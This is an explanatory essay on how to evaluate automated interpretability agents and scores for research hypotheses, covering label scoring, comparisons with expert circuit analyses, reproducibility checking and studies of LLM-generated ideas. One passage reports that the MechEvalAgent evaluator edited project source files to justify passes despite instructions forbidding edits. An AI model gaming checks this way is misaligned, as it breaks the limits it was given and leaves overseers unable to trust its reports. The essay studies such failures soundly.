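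A high detection score can overstate how precise a label is. The researchers tested each label on 100 activating texts and 100 others, although a typical feature activates on fewer than one text in 10,000. Suppose a label gives the right answer on 95% of both kinds. Among 10,000 ordinary texts, it would probably pick out the one that activates the feature, along with about 500 that don't. Testing the label on texts that fit it but don't activate the feature would expose this problem much faster than testing on random texts.

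The choice of activating texts matters too. Paulo and colleagues found that labels written from the strongest activations were specific but often failed on weaker ones. Someone who scored those labels only on the strongest activations would miss these failures.

### Labels that fit but don't help

A label can pass all these tests and still be uninteresting. Paulo and colleagues show a feature whose label, about feminine pronouns and nouns, scored 0.95 on detection and 0.88 on fuzzing. A vague label about nouns for people, places and ideas scored only 0.68 and 0.56. The scores separate the clear label from the vague one, but researchers learn almost nothing from the clear one, because any competent language model has to represent "she" somehow. Checking a promise score against these results would only test whether it tracks how well a label fits its feature.

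A label can also describe when a feature is active but miss what the feature does. In Gemma 2 9B, activating feature 157 of layer 32 makes the model write words associated with reputation. The texts that activate the feature are harder to describe, and its label scored only 0.6 on detection, where guessing would score 0.5.

Intervention scoring was designed for such cases. The researcher generates text with and without an intervention on the feature, and a language model estimates how probable the label is given each text:

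score = average of [log P(label | altered text) − log P(label | normal text)]

If the altered text is full of words like "renown" and "prestige", the label "words about reputation" becomes more probable and the score rises. Very strong interventions can make almost any feature look easy to describe, because they can force the model to repeat a single word. The researchers therefore compare features at the same intervention strength, measured by how much it shifts the model's next-token predictions.

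Fuzzing and intervention scores had a slight negative correlation across features, so someone who uses only fuzzing will discard some features whose effects are easy to describe. The correlation doesn't mean that accurate labels make bad causal predictions, because each feature had separate labels for its inputs and its effects.

A low score is also ambiguous. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* points out that these methods mix the quality of the label with how interpretable the feature is, so a clear feature with a badly written label can score as low as one with no simple description. The paper adapts the methods to score features without writing labels first. This helps people compare sparse autoencoders, but it can't evaluate a particular label. InterpAgent, a newer system, still relies mostly on measures of fit.

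### Comparing an agent with published research

A common way to test hypotheses about a component's role is to give an agent a component that experts have already explained and see whether the agent reaches the same explanation. Haklay and colleagues did this with six published analyses of circuits, which are sets of components that together carry out a task. In each circuit, the experts had grouped the components with similar roles.

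| Task | Model | Components | Groups | Share in largest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete the John-and-Mary sentence | GPT-2 small | 18 | 6 | 22% |
| The same task | Pythia-160M | 14 | 7 | 29% |
| Give a war an end year after its start year | GPT-2 small | 12 | 2 | 67% |
| Complete a three-letter acronym | GPT-2 small | 8 | 3 | 50% |
| Recall the colour of an object | GPT-2 medium | 27 | 3 | 41% |
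| Recall which object is in a box | LLaMA-7B | 64 | 4 | 63% |

The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.1 and averaged 14.2 tool calls per component. It could view attention patterns, patch activations and see which words a component's output favoured. The researchers compared it with a baseline in which the same model wrote its explanation in a single pass, using a fixed set of results from ten prompts. GPT-5 then matched each explanation to one of the experts' descriptions for that circuit. A match was correct if the experts had put the component in the group with that description.

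Both systems came fairly close to the experts but usually did not fully agree with them. The agent did no better overall than the one-shot baseline, even though it designed its own experiments.

The last column of the table, calculated from the published groups, shows that a high match rate can be easy to get. A system that described every component as a member of the largest group would be right 67% of the time on the war task without running an experiment. The judge also had to choose from a short list, so a poor explanation could count as correct because the other options fit it even less well.

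### Doubtful expert labels

Sometimes the agent disagrees with the experts because their label is doubtful. For example, experts labeled head 2.6 of Pythia-160M a previous-token head, but the agent's experiments didn't consistently show it attending to the previous token. Haklay and colleagues therefore checked the head on 150 texts from the Pile, a large collection of general writing, and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases.

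This is still far more often than chance, and a head can behave differently on general text than on the task experts named it for, so the label may be incomplete rather than wrong. But a judge that uses the label as the answer key would mark down an agent that described the exceptions.

More labels are doubtful in the box task, which uses prompts such as "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q". The experts had labelled 40 heads as "value fetchers", which find the object in the requested box and copy it forward. Haklay and colleagues tested all 40 on 500 prompts, and only 12 attended most to the correct object in more than half of the prompts. Head 15.5 fits its label well, since it attended most to the correct object 90% of the time and its output never favoured a wrong object from the prompt. Head 24.5 attended most to the correct object 17% of the time, and its output favoured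 a wrong one 66% of the time.

The 40 heads could still retrieve the right object together, even if many of them are unreliable alone. In that case, the label fits the group but not every head. A hypothesis should therefore specify whether it concerns one component or several, because the same results can support one claim and refute the other.

### The same verdict for different research

Matching a system's final explanations also doesn't show how it reached them. While studying head 9.9 of GPT-2 small, the agent wrote new prompts about companies and other non-human entities and concluded that the head picks out the recipient only when the recipient is a person. The one-shot baseline couldn't run such a test, but both systems get full credit if the judge matches their explanations to the right group.

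The agent also concluded that the head carries information about position rather than the identity of a name. This fits poorly with the published account, in which the experts describe a head that copies the name. A judge choosing among six descriptions could easily overlook the difference.

Haklay and colleagues see the agent's ability to test its ideas as an advantage that the evaluation doesn't measure. That may be true, but the results are also consistent with the extra experiments adding little. Asking both systems to predict the head's behaviour on new prompts would help to distinguish these explanations. An agent that had really learned that the head ignores companies should make better predictions about sentences that mention them.

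The essay *Can we safely automate alignment research* distinguishes judging research from judging the process that produced it, and notes that most real evaluations mix the two. Judging an interpretability hypothesis takes some of both, because a correct explanation with no supporting experiment may be a lucky guess or something the model remembers.

### Memory and informed guessing

To test for memorisation, Haklay and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.1 to describe the John-and-Mary circuit in GPT-2 small without running any experiments. It named every head in five of the six published groups and wrongly added two others. GPT-5, the judge, had also memorised parts of the circuit.

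Nothing in the agent's ordinary work made this obvious. It never mentioned recognising the task, it mostly avoided the original paper's terms, and its explanations still contained mistakes. A researcher who didn't ask directly could have assumed it was working only from the data.

Claude did not recognise the published analysis of the box task, but it guessed a similar mechanism. It suggested that some heads link objects to boxes, others carry that information forward, and later heads retrieve the object. It placed retrieval in layers 8 to 11, whereas the experts' value fetchers are in layers 14 to 29. That mistake wouldn't matter much in the evaluation, which supplies the component's location and tests only the explanation of what it does.

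The researchers then tested whether the systems were relying on memory by corrupting the experimental results. For each tool, they shuffled the real values and mixed the two versions:

corrupted result = (1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result

The systems received the real results at α = 0 and only shuffled ones at α = 1. Performance changed little up to about α = 0.7, then fell sharply for both systems. A system that only repeated the published answer would have performed equally well at every α.

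The flat part of the curve is harder to interpret, because the systems may have found the pattern despite the noise, or memory may have helped them while the results still looked plausible. Suppose a head gives 0.8 of its attention to the recipient's name. At α = 0.6, the name keeps 0.32, and the shuffled copy adds 0.48 to some random word. The random word then gets more attention than the name in that prompt, but only the recipient's name stands out in all ten prompts, so a careful reader could still identify the pattern. At α = 0.9, the name keeps only 0.08, which makes the pattern much fainter.

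The test rules out pure recitation, but it can't show how well the systems would do without memorized answers. To measure that, researchers need components whose roles they know but haven't published. Small transformers built to carry out a known computation would work, as long as the answers aren't online.

### Swapping heads

Haklay and colleagues also propose a measure that doesn't need expert explanations. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's predictions. They swap the weights that determine where the heads attend (KQ), then separately swap those that determine what the heads copy (OV). The distance between two heads is the average effect:

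distance = ½ × (shift after swapping KQ + shift after swapping OV)

The shift is the Jensen–Shannon distance between the model's next-token predictions before and after the swap, which is zero if they are identical. The researchers measured it on 40 prompts for every pair of heads in a circuit, then used the distances to score each grouping. For one head, let *a* be its mean distance from the other heads in its group and *b* its mean distance from the nearest other group. Its silhouette score is:

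s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

The score runs from −1 to 1. A head with *a* = 0.20 and *b* = 0.25 scores 0.20, which is about the average score for the experts' groups in the GPT-2 small circuit for John and Mary.

| Task | Random groups | Experts' groups | Agent's groups | One-shot groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John and Mary, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| John and Mary, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
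| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Object colours | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

The war task is missing, presumably because all its attention heads belong to one group. Every kind of grouping scored higher than the random ones, and the experts' groups usually scored highest. On four of the five tasks, groupings that scored higher also tended to agree more with the experts' groups. The exception was Pythia-160M, where the two were almost unrelated. That circuit contains the doubtful head 2.6, so either the measure or the published groups could be wrong.

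The silhouette score tests which heads belong together, but not what they do. A system that correctly grouped three heads that copy names but described them as tracking commas would get the same score as one that described them correctly. The score also can't be used to evaluate a claim about a single head, such as that L4.H1 of Pythia-1B tracks beliefs. It is best suited to choosing between groupings of the same circuit.

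### Rerunning the experiments

For a full research project, the verdict also depends on whether the experiments happened as described. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, built MechEvalAgent to check this. It runs on Claude Code and makes three kinds of checks using the project's plan, code, data and report, along with a guide to the code.

- Coherence: whether the code follows the plan, and whether the results support the conclusion.
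- Reproducibility: whether the code runs, and whether an agent that hasn't seen the report gets the same results.
- Generalisability: whether the finding holds for another model, new data or a related task.

The Mechanist paper contains a discrepancy that a coherence check could catch. In its study of how unsafe behaviour passes between models, the main text gives Qwen3.5-9B as the starting model for both teacher and student, but the appendix names Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the teacher. This experiment normally uses the same starting model for both, so a reader needs to know which description is correct.

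Bai and colleagues tested MechEvalAgent on 30 projects. Ten were agents' attempts to replicate published work, ten were agents' answers to open questions, and ten were repositories written by people. Some of the problems it found would change the verdict on a hypothesis. In one replication, the agent reported strong support for its circuit, although the circuit's measured performance was −4.2% of the full model's. In another project, ablating the supposed circuit had only 0.73 times the effect of ablating random components.

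Other problems were less serious. Over 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility check, but many failures came from missing packages or mismatched array sizes, which agents often fixed in the next block of code. A crash is not evidence against a hypothesis, so it makes sense to record an unfinished test as "unresolved". Counting it as a failure would penalise hypotheses that are hard to code.

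The way MechEvalAgent combines its checks also raises the failure rate. It runs each evaluation three times and passes an item only if all three runs pass it. If each run wrongly failed 5% of sound items, and the errors were independent, a sound item would fail 14% of the time, and 79% of projects with ten sound items would have at least one failure. The real errors are probably not independent, but even so, the share of projects with any failure is a poor measure of how many findings are wrong.

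MechEvalAgent agreed more than 80% of the time with human experts who used the same checklists. It caught 67 of the 87 problems the experts found and reported 51 others. When the researchers stopped it from running code, or gave it only the report, agreement fell to about 45% on average. MechEvalAgent usually took under an hour, while people averaged 2.2 hours.

Some of the 51 extra problems are clearly real. In a project on acronyms, MechEvalAgent got a correlation of 0.72 instead of the reported 0.66 because the original code had used only the first 20 examples, and the expert had missed this error. Others are disagreements about the checklist, such as whether repeated code counts as redundant. The experts rated MechEvalAgent's evaluations above 4.7 out of 5 on average, but they were also authors of the paper, and only one expert reviewed each project. This makes the high rating weaker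 evidence that the extra problems are real than it would otherwise be.

In one of the 20 problems that only people found, an agent had reported an effect of +0.13 for a neuron in a multilingual task, but the figure came from translation alone, not the average over the whole task. The claim would be wrong even if every number in the calculation were reproducible.

The evaluator also needs supervision. In early runs, MechEvalAgent sometimes edited a project's source files to justify a pass, although its instructions forbade edits. Bai and colleagues restricted its access to the files and tracked changes to them. In a talk about the project, *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tan (2025) said the team did not know how to evaluate the evaluator.

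A verdict should judge whether a claim generalises separately from whether it is true. If head L4.H1 supports belief answers in Pythia-1B but no head does the same in another model, the original claim about Pythia-1B is still true, only less useful. Experts also disagreed with MechEvalAgent about what counted as generalising, especially when it checked only whether a broad pattern, such as the function of early layers, appeared in a new model.

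### Reproducing claims from sixteen papers

Wang and colleagues had Mechanist, Claude Code and AI Scientist reproduce claims from 16 interpretability papers, giving each system only the claim, not the paper or its code. Three experts and two LLM judges, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored the 48 attempts on data use, experimental design, execution and analysis.

Both the experts and the language models put Mechanist first and AI Scientist last, but the experts saw larger gaps between the systems. They scored Mechanist between 83% and 92% on the four criteria, about 9 to 13 points above Claude Code and 31 to 38 points above AI Scientist. Wang and colleagues suggest that the experts were better at noticing subtle mistakes. For example, Claude Code replaced a specified steering method with another and used a fixed steering strength instead of tuning it. Another possible reason is that the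 language models used a narrower range of scores for everything.

Differences between an LLM judge's scores and experts' scores matter when a pass mark turns scores into verdicts, even if both rank the experiments in the same order. Suppose experts give two experiments 85 and 50, and the judge gives them 80 and 72. With a pass mark of 70, the judge would accept the second experiment, which the experts would reject.

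The study also included no deliberately false claims. All 16 claims came from papers that reported them as findings, and one scoring criterion was whether the system's conclusion agreed with the paper or plausibly explained the difference. A system that tended to confirm whatever it was given could therefore score well. Adding altered claims, such as a published result with the wrong attention head number, would measure how often each system accepts a false claim. The researchers who ran the comparison also built Mechanist, so a replication by another group would be more convincing.

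False acceptances are a particular concern when a system can retry its tests. If a result fails Mechanist's reliability checks, the system revises the hypothesis or the experiment and tests again until a result passes or the budget runs out. If a false hypothesis had a 10% chance of passing each round and was never firmly rejected, it would have a 27% chance of passing within three rounds. The record of a verdict should therefore include the number of earlier attempts.

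### Verification without a judge

Tan calls interpretability a "dream problem" for research agents because the experiments need only a model and some compute, and interventions can test many of the claims. A more ambitious argument is that interpretability progress can be verified automatically, so agents could improve their methods without waiting for human review.

According to the argument, a good method looks inside a model to answer questions about its behaviour more accurately, or with less computing, than experiments on its inputs and outputs can. One such question is which of several training examples would improve the model most. Finding the answer by brute force is slow, but researchers need to do it only once and can then check any number of methods against it. One agent develops a method on some questions, and another uses it on questions that the first has never seen. A program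 then compares the method's accuracy and computing use with those of the best approach that doesn't look inside the model.

This would avoid two problems in the circuit comparisons. The answers come from running the model, so they don't depend on experts' labels, and an agent can't have memorized them because nobody has published them. The proposal also excludes rewards from LLM judges, since an agent trained on those rewards could learn the judge's biases instead of learning about the model.

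However, the result shows how well a method works overall, not whether a particular hypothesis is true. A method that produced 1,000 feature labels might improve predictions even if 300 of the labels were wrong. To test a single hypothesis, researchers could compare predictions made with and without it. For L4.H1, they would tell one agent that the head tracks beliefs, tell another that it copies cities, and give a third neither hypothesis. All three would predict how zeroing the head affects the model's accuracy on new prompts, including some that mention a city but nobody's belief. If accuracy fell on those prompts too, the agent given the copying hypothesis should have the smallest errors.

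Such a test would need to keep the correct answers and the scoring program where the agents it evaluates can't change them. MechEvalAgent's edits to source files show why. The test wouldn't work for questions that nobody can answer by brute force, such as whether a model is pursuing a goal over a longer period than any test covers.

Even where it works, the test measures whether a hypothesis improves predictions, not whether the predictions matter. The feminine-pronoun label would probably pass easily.

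## Checking whether the scores predicted the results

After testing a set of hypotheses, researchers can check whether the high-scoring ones did better. This requires scoring the hypotheses before testing them and including some with low scores. Such data are rare because tests take work and people prefer to test ideas they like. A group at Stanford University gathered some by collecting ratings of ideas about prompting language models in 2024, then paying other researchers to carry out some of the ideas.

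### Rating ideas that nobody had tried

*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) compared ideas from 49 researchers with those from an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each researcher chose one of seven topics, such as factual accuracy or coding, and the agent supplied an idea on the same topic. All the ideas followed the same template, and a language model rewrote them in the same style. In a small test, experts were right only half the time when they guessed whether an idea came from a researcher or the agent.

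Seventy-nine reviewers then scored the ideas from 1 to 10 without knowing who had written them. Some people both wrote and reviewed, so 104 took part in all.

| Ideas | Novelty | Excitement | Feasibility | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by researchers | 4.84 | 4.55 | 6.61 | 4.68 |
| Written by the agent, chosen by its ranker | 5.64 | 5.19 | 6.34 | 4.85 |
| Written by the agent, chosen by the first author | 5.81 | 5.46 | 6.44 | 5.34 |

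The agent's lead in novelty was statistically significant whether the analysis treated each review, each idea or each reviewer as one observation. The last two analyses matter because reviews of the same idea aren't independent, and some reviewers are stricter than others. But the agent wasn't compared with the researchers' best ideas. Thirty-seven of the 49 researchers thought of their idea during the study, and on average the researchers placed their idea in the top 43% of their past ideas.

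The agent wrote 4,000 short ideas per topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest. An idea counted as a duplicate if the similarity between its embedding and that of an earlier idea was above 0.8. Only about 200 ideas per topic remained, and new ones became rarer as the agent kept writing. Even if the threshold was too strict and 400 ideas were actually distinct, 90% of the 4,000 would be repeats.

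Claude ranked the surviving ideas by comparing them in pairs over five rounds, with one point for each win. Si and colleagues had first tested this ranker on submissions to a machine-learning conference, rewritten as proposals. Given one accepted and one rejected paper, it picked the accepted one 71.4% of the time. It did much worse on the ideas in the study, distinguishing the quarter that reviewers rated highest from the quarter they rated lowest with 53.3% accuracy, where guessing would score 50%.

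Disagreement among the reviewers explains part of this, since half of them predicted the other half's verdicts only 56.1% of the time. The two tests also used different material. A proposal rewritten from a finished paper describes a project that somebody has already debugged, and may contain hints of how well it worked. An interpretability judge that can tell published findings from rejected papers might also fail on hypotheses that nobody has tested.

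### The same ideas after 100 hours of work

In the follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out 19 of the human ideas and 24 of the LLM ideas. Each researcher had three months to run the experiments and write a four-page paper, and the work took 103 hours on average. Another 58 experts reviewed the papers and code without knowing where the ideas came from.

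Researchers chose their topics but received randomly assigned ideas within them, so nobody could pick the more promising ones. They could change details such as datasets but not the proposed method, and the organisers checked every change. Reviewers gave human and LLM ideas almost the same scores for faithfulness to the original idea (6.48 and 6.42) and identical scores for code quality. Careless work on the LLM ideas is therefore unlikely to explain the results, although researchers spent less time on those ideas (94 hours, against 113 for human ideas).

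| Measure | Human ideas before | After | Change | LLM ideas before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | −0.01 | 5.78 | 4.73 | −1.05 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | +0.08 | 5.65 | 3.90 | −1.76 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | −0.05 | 6.00 | 4.13 | −1.88 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | −0.63 | 5.38 | 3.41 | −1.98 |

The LLM ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. The human ideas finished ahead on all four, but with 43 projects, leads of this size could be due to chance. Some of the leads look significant if each of the 181 reviews is counted as a separate observation, but four or five reviewers read each paper, so their scores aren't independent. There is therefore good evidence that the LLM ideas lost their lead, but only weak evidence that the human ideas were better.

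### Why the scores fell

Si and colleagues checked whether the LLM ideas' scores fell more because some of the ideas had to be simplified. Six of them proposed having people evaluate the results, which the researchers replaced with automatic scoring to save time and money. Without those six, the LLM ideas' scores still fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores.

The reviewers also had more to judge after the experiments. Beforehand, many assumed that a method would work. One wrote that an idea would be exciting enough to publish if the experiments showed significant improvements. Afterwards, almost every review discussed the results, and many pointed out missing comparisons or heavy computing requirements that nobody had mentioned before.

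Luck in the original ratings may also explain part of the drop. The 24 LLM ideas had averaged 6.00 for expected effectiveness, compared with about 5.5 for all the LLM ideas in the first study. The 19 human ideas had averaged 4.83, compared with 5.10 for all 49. The random draw may have picked LLM ideas that generous reviewers had rated and human ideas that harsh reviewers had rated, in which case new reviewers would score both groups closer to their usual averages. If those differences were entirely luck, they would account for up to 0.8 points of the 1.83-point difference between the two groups' changes in effectiveness. By the same calculation, luck would account for only about 0.1 points of the 1.04-point difference for novelty.

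The fall in novelty is harder to explain, because the methods hadn't changed. Disappointing results may have made the reviewers less generous about everything else, or reading a full paper may have made it easier for them to recognise earlier work. The study can't separate these explanations, so a novelty rating collected after a test may partly reflect the result and can't replace one collected before.

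All the ideas were prompting techniques, and the model that wrote them dates from June 2024, so newer models' ideas might hold up better. A claim about an attention head is also different from a method meant to improve performance. But reviewers of interpretability hypotheses could make the same mistake of giving credit for an experiment they imagine succeeding.

### Ranking ideas from the same source

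The drop in the averages shows that reviewers overrated the LLM ideas as a group. In a pool that is entirely machine-written, overrating every hypothesis by two points would leave the ranking unchanged. It matters more whether the LLM ideas with higher ratings did better than the LLM ideas with lower ones. Si and colleagues report the correlation between each idea's scores before and after execution:

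| Ideas | Novelty | Excitement | Effectiveness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 LLM ideas | −0.02 | −0.32 | 0.17 | −0.09 |
| 19 human ideas | −0.08 | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.16 |

The early ratings appeared nearly useless for ranking, with a correlation of −0.09, but that estimate is uncertain, with a 95% interval from −0.48 to 0.32. Even the −0.32 correlation for excitement could be due to chance.

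Noisy ratings also pull a correlation towards zero, by an amount that depends on the reliability of both sets of scores:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability before × reliability after)

If the ratings had a reliability of 0.4 before testing and 0.6 after (invented figures), a true correlation of 0.5 would appear as only 0.24. The study therefore provides no evidence that expert ratings can be used to rank untested ideas, but it is too small to show that they can't.

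Better wording can also raise an idea's score when no one has tested whether the idea itself is better. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (Li and Chen, 2026) compared ideas that researchers had carried out with untested rewrites of them in a blind study of 26 pairs. A judge that read only the text preferred the rewrite in ten pairs, and giving it a literature search didn't prevent this. Some of the rewrites may have been improvements, but the judge had no experimental evidence that they were.

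### Novelty among methods that won

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents try to train ten kinds of unwanted behaviour out of small language models. One was sycophancy, in which a model gives up a correct answer to agree with the user. Each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, trained a model for about 30 minutes and received a score on several benchmarks. The agents tested many methods, so novelty could be compared with results, although these were training methods rather than claims about model internals.

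The researchers measured novelty on two scales from 1 to 100. Dissimilarity is how much a method differs from anything published, and surprise is how unlikely a researcher who knew the literature would be to think of it. Separate scales help with ideas like the knitting-pattern hypothesis, which resembles nothing in print but is still obvious. Three language models with web search scored each method twice on both scales.

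The comparison covered 30 ideas from human researchers, a matching sample of the agents' typical ideas, and seven winners, one for each behaviour that people had proposed ideas about. Chen and colleagues chart the averages but don't state in the text that the winners were more novel than the typical ideas. They give novelty scores for two winning methods, 39 for sycophancy and 42 for power seeking. The human ideas scored 36 and 41. On both scales, scores from 21 to 40 mean a close variant or an obvious combination of known methods, so at least these two winners were not especially novel.

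They also reran the search on those two behaviours with a filter that rejected any method scoring 60 or less for surprise. The new winners scored 64 and 66. On the benchmarks, the filtered search did better than the original on sycophancy and about as well on power seeking. In a separate audit, where another model invented new conversations to provoke the behaviour, the new winners did much better than the original ones on power seeking and worse on sycophancy. A search restricted to surprising methods can therefore still find good ones, but mixed results on two behaviours don't show that surprise predicts success.

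A score can appear to predict success when it doesn't. In the same project, a language model rated how complex each method was, and more complex methods tended to score higher on the benchmarks. But the agents' methods became more complex and more successful as a run went on, and among methods from the same stage, the correlation weakened or reversed. An interpretability agent that revises its hypotheses could produce the same misleading correlation, so it is safer to compare hypotheses from the same round.

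The winners' results are also somewhat inflated. Each winner was the best of roughly 150 scored methods. If all 150 were equally good, the best would still score about 2.6 standard errors above its true level by luck. A fresh test of each winner, such as the audit, largely removes this bias.

### Novelty and later papers

Another way to check a hypothesis is to see whether other researchers later pursue it. *Continuous Knowledge Metabolism* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this for 50 machine-learning topics. Its system, CKM, reads papers in two-month batches, keeps notes on what has changed and proposes about three hypotheses per batch. A hypothesis is a "hit" if GPT-4o rates its match with a later paper at 6 or more out of 10. GPT-4o separately scores each hypothesis for originality, without seeing the later papers.

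They compared a basic version (CKM-Lite) with one that also labels each change in the literature (CKM-Full) and with a single prompt containing all the papers.

| System | Originality, 1 to 10 | Hits | Topics with a hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CKM-Lite | 4.20 | 5.8% | 36 of 50 |
| Single prompt | 4.77 | 3.0% | 15 of 50 |
| CKM-Full | 5.64 | 1.4% | 11 of 50 |

The more original a system's hypotheses were on average, the fewer of them matched later papers. But with only three systems, the two rankings would be exactly reversed by chance one time in six. The systems also differ in other ways. Tao and colleagues don't report whether, within a single system, the more original hypotheses matched later papers less often, which is what someone ranking a pool of hypotheses would need to know.

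The paper compares hypotheses by what prompted them. When several recent papers had reached similar conclusions, 3.8% of the resulting hypotheses were hits, compared with 0.8% when new evidence contradicted earlier findings. Novelty scores were nearly the same in both cases, so novelty doesn't explain the difference. However, the detailed breakdown for CKM-Full covers all 12 of its hits, and none were prompted by papers reaching similar conclusions. The 3.8% must therefore come from another set of hypotheses, which the paper doesn't identify.

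Also, a hit shows only that somebody pursued a similar idea, not whether the idea held up in experiments. People are more likely to pursue an idea when it is an obvious next step, and Tao and colleagues acknowledge that the measure penalises directions the field hasn't reached yet. This almost guarantees a negative relation between originality and hits, so that relation is no reason to think that original hypotheses are more often false. One of the 50 topics was the interpretability of neural networks, but the paper gives no separate results for it.

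### Testing every score band

In interpretability, Yan and colleagues collected expert ratings of hypotheses and also tested the hypotheses, but they compared three sources of hypotheses rather than checking whether higher-rated ones did better. A group with its own pool could run a more direct check:

1. Score every hypothesis and save the scores, together with the exact wording, the prompt and the name of the judge.
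2. Write down the test for each hypothesis and the result that would count as success.
3. Sort the pool into bands by score and choose hypotheses at random from every band.
4. Run the tests with the same limits on time and retries.
5. Have someone who can't see the scores judge the outcomes.
6. Compare the score's performance with random choice and with a simple rival score.

Saving everything first prevents people from adjusting a score or prediction after they see the result. Similarly, before training, each of Chen and colleagues' agents writes a short paper on its method with no results in it, and the system locks the text.

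With 200 hypotheses in five bands of 40, testing ten from each band takes 50 tests. Testing only the top band would not show how often lower-scoring hypotheses succeed. If 40% of the top band succeeded, the score could be excellent, or 40% of all the hypotheses could be good, whatever their scores.

Testing only the top band also makes a useful score look weak, because the hypotheses in it have similar scores. If the scores follow a bell curve and correlate at 0.5 with the results across the whole pool, the correlation within the top fifth is only about 0.26. A correlation of 0.3 falls to about 0.15.

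Selecting hypotheses by a combined score can create a misleading relationship between novelty and failure. Suppose judges rate novelty and plausibility from 1 to 5, and researchers test only hypotheses whose ratings add up to at least 8. A hypothesis rated 3 for novelty then needs a 5 for plausibility, while one rated 5 for novelty needs only a 3. Even if the two ratings were unrelated in the whole pool, the more novel hypotheses among those tested would tend to be less plausible and would probably fail more often.

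Researchers who want more successes along the way can test more of the top band, provided they correct for it afterwards. Suppose they test 20 of the 40 hypotheses in the top band and 30 of the 160 in the rest, with these invented results:

| Band | Hypotheses | Tested | Worthwhile | Estimated worthwhile in the band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top fifth | 40 | 20 | 8 | 16 |
| The rest | 160 | 30 | 3 | 16 |

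About 32 of the 200 hypotheses are worthwhile, so choosing at random would succeed 16% of the time, compared with 40% for choosing from the top band. The score is useful, but about half of the worthwhile hypotheses lie outside the top band. That share is a rough estimate, because three successes in 30 tests are consistent with anything from about 3 to 42 worthwhile hypotheses outside the top band.

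### Fair tests and simple rivals

Anyone who knows the scores can influence the outcomes without intending to. A researcher might fix a crashed script five times for a high-scoring hypothesis but give up on a low-scoring one after one crash. The agent that writes the code can do the same if the score is in its prompt. Hiding the scores and setting the same retry limit for every hypothesis prevents this. Tests that never finish need a separate count in each score band, because complicated hypotheses may score well and their tests may crash more often.

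The outcome also has to match what the score is supposed to predict. Researchers can fairly test a predicted probability by checking whether the hypothesis held up, but this doesn't test a novelty score. To check novelty scores, they need to search the literature thoroughly for a sample of hypotheses from every score band. To check scores for promise, they could ask people who know a hypothesis's result but not its score how much the result changed their plans.

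Comparing the score with random choice takes no extra tests, because the tested hypotheses are a random sample from each band. Weighting each band's success rate by the band's size gives the rate that random choice would achieve. Random choice can do better than people expect, so a score's results can look more impressive than they are without this comparison. *Budgeted Subset Refinement for Execution-Aware LLM Research Ideation* (Zhang, 2026) compared ways of choosing which machine-written ideas a language model should improve. Choosing at random produced an average of 22.2 strong, distinct ideas per run, compared with 23.7 for the best method. A small language model judged the ideas and nobody carried them out, so the study is weak evidence about real results.

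A simple baseline score could be the length of the hypothesis, its distance to the nearest abstract, or how much zeroing the component worsens the model's predictions on ordinary text. If an LLM judge's scores correlate at 0.30 with the results and the zeroing scores correlate at 0.28, the judge predicts the results only slightly better. A language model's direct forecast of the result, like those in Bansal and colleagues' study, is a stronger baseline. Chen and colleagues propose training such forecasters so that slow experiments go to the most promising ideas.

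Researchers can check many scores against the same 50 results, as long as no judge has seen the results. But the more scores they try, the more likely it is that one will seem to predict the results by luck. If they tried 20 unrelated and useless scores, the highest correlation would average about 0.27. The score that does best therefore needs a second check on hypotheses that weren't used to choose it.

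### How much 50 tests can show

A correlation r from n tests has an approximate 95% interval that is easiest to calculate on a transformed scale:

z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)], with limits z ± 1.96/√(n − 3)

Converting the limits back gives the interval for r. For an observed correlation of 0.3, the intervals are:

| Hypotheses tested | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 20 | −0.16 to 0.66 |
| 50 | 0.02 to 0.53 |
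| 100 | 0.11 to 0.47 |
| 200 | 0.17 to 0.42 |
| 400 | 0.21 to 0.39 |

Fifty tests can show that a score is probably better than nothing, but not by how much. If the scores follow a bell curve, choosing the top fifth of a pool raises the average result by about 1.4r standard deviations, where r is the correlation between scores and results. If r is 0.3 in 50 tests, the estimated gain is 0.42 standard deviations, but the confidence interval runs from 0.03 to 0.75. The score could therefore be anywhere from hardly worth computing to very useful.

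Pass-or-fail verdicts make this worse when good hypotheses are rare. If 10% of the pool is good and the score is useless, testing ten hypotheses from the top band will turn up no good ones 35% of the time and two or more 26% of the time. Recording the size of the effect, such as how far accuracy fell, keeps more information than a pass or fail. But effect sizes are comparable only between similar tests, so a drop in accuracy on belief questions shouldn't go on the same scale as a feature label's detection score.

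Interpretability has an advantage here because its tests can be quick. The 43 projects in the execution study took about 4,400 hours of researchers' time. Testing 400 hypotheses about attention heads, at the earlier estimate of 67 cents per hypothesis for forty ablations, would cost about $270 in computing and take 89 hours on one processor, plus the time to write and check the code. Groups whose hypotheses require fine-tuning several models can't run that many tests. They could follow the same rules across several projects and combine the results, after checking that the score works about equally well in each.
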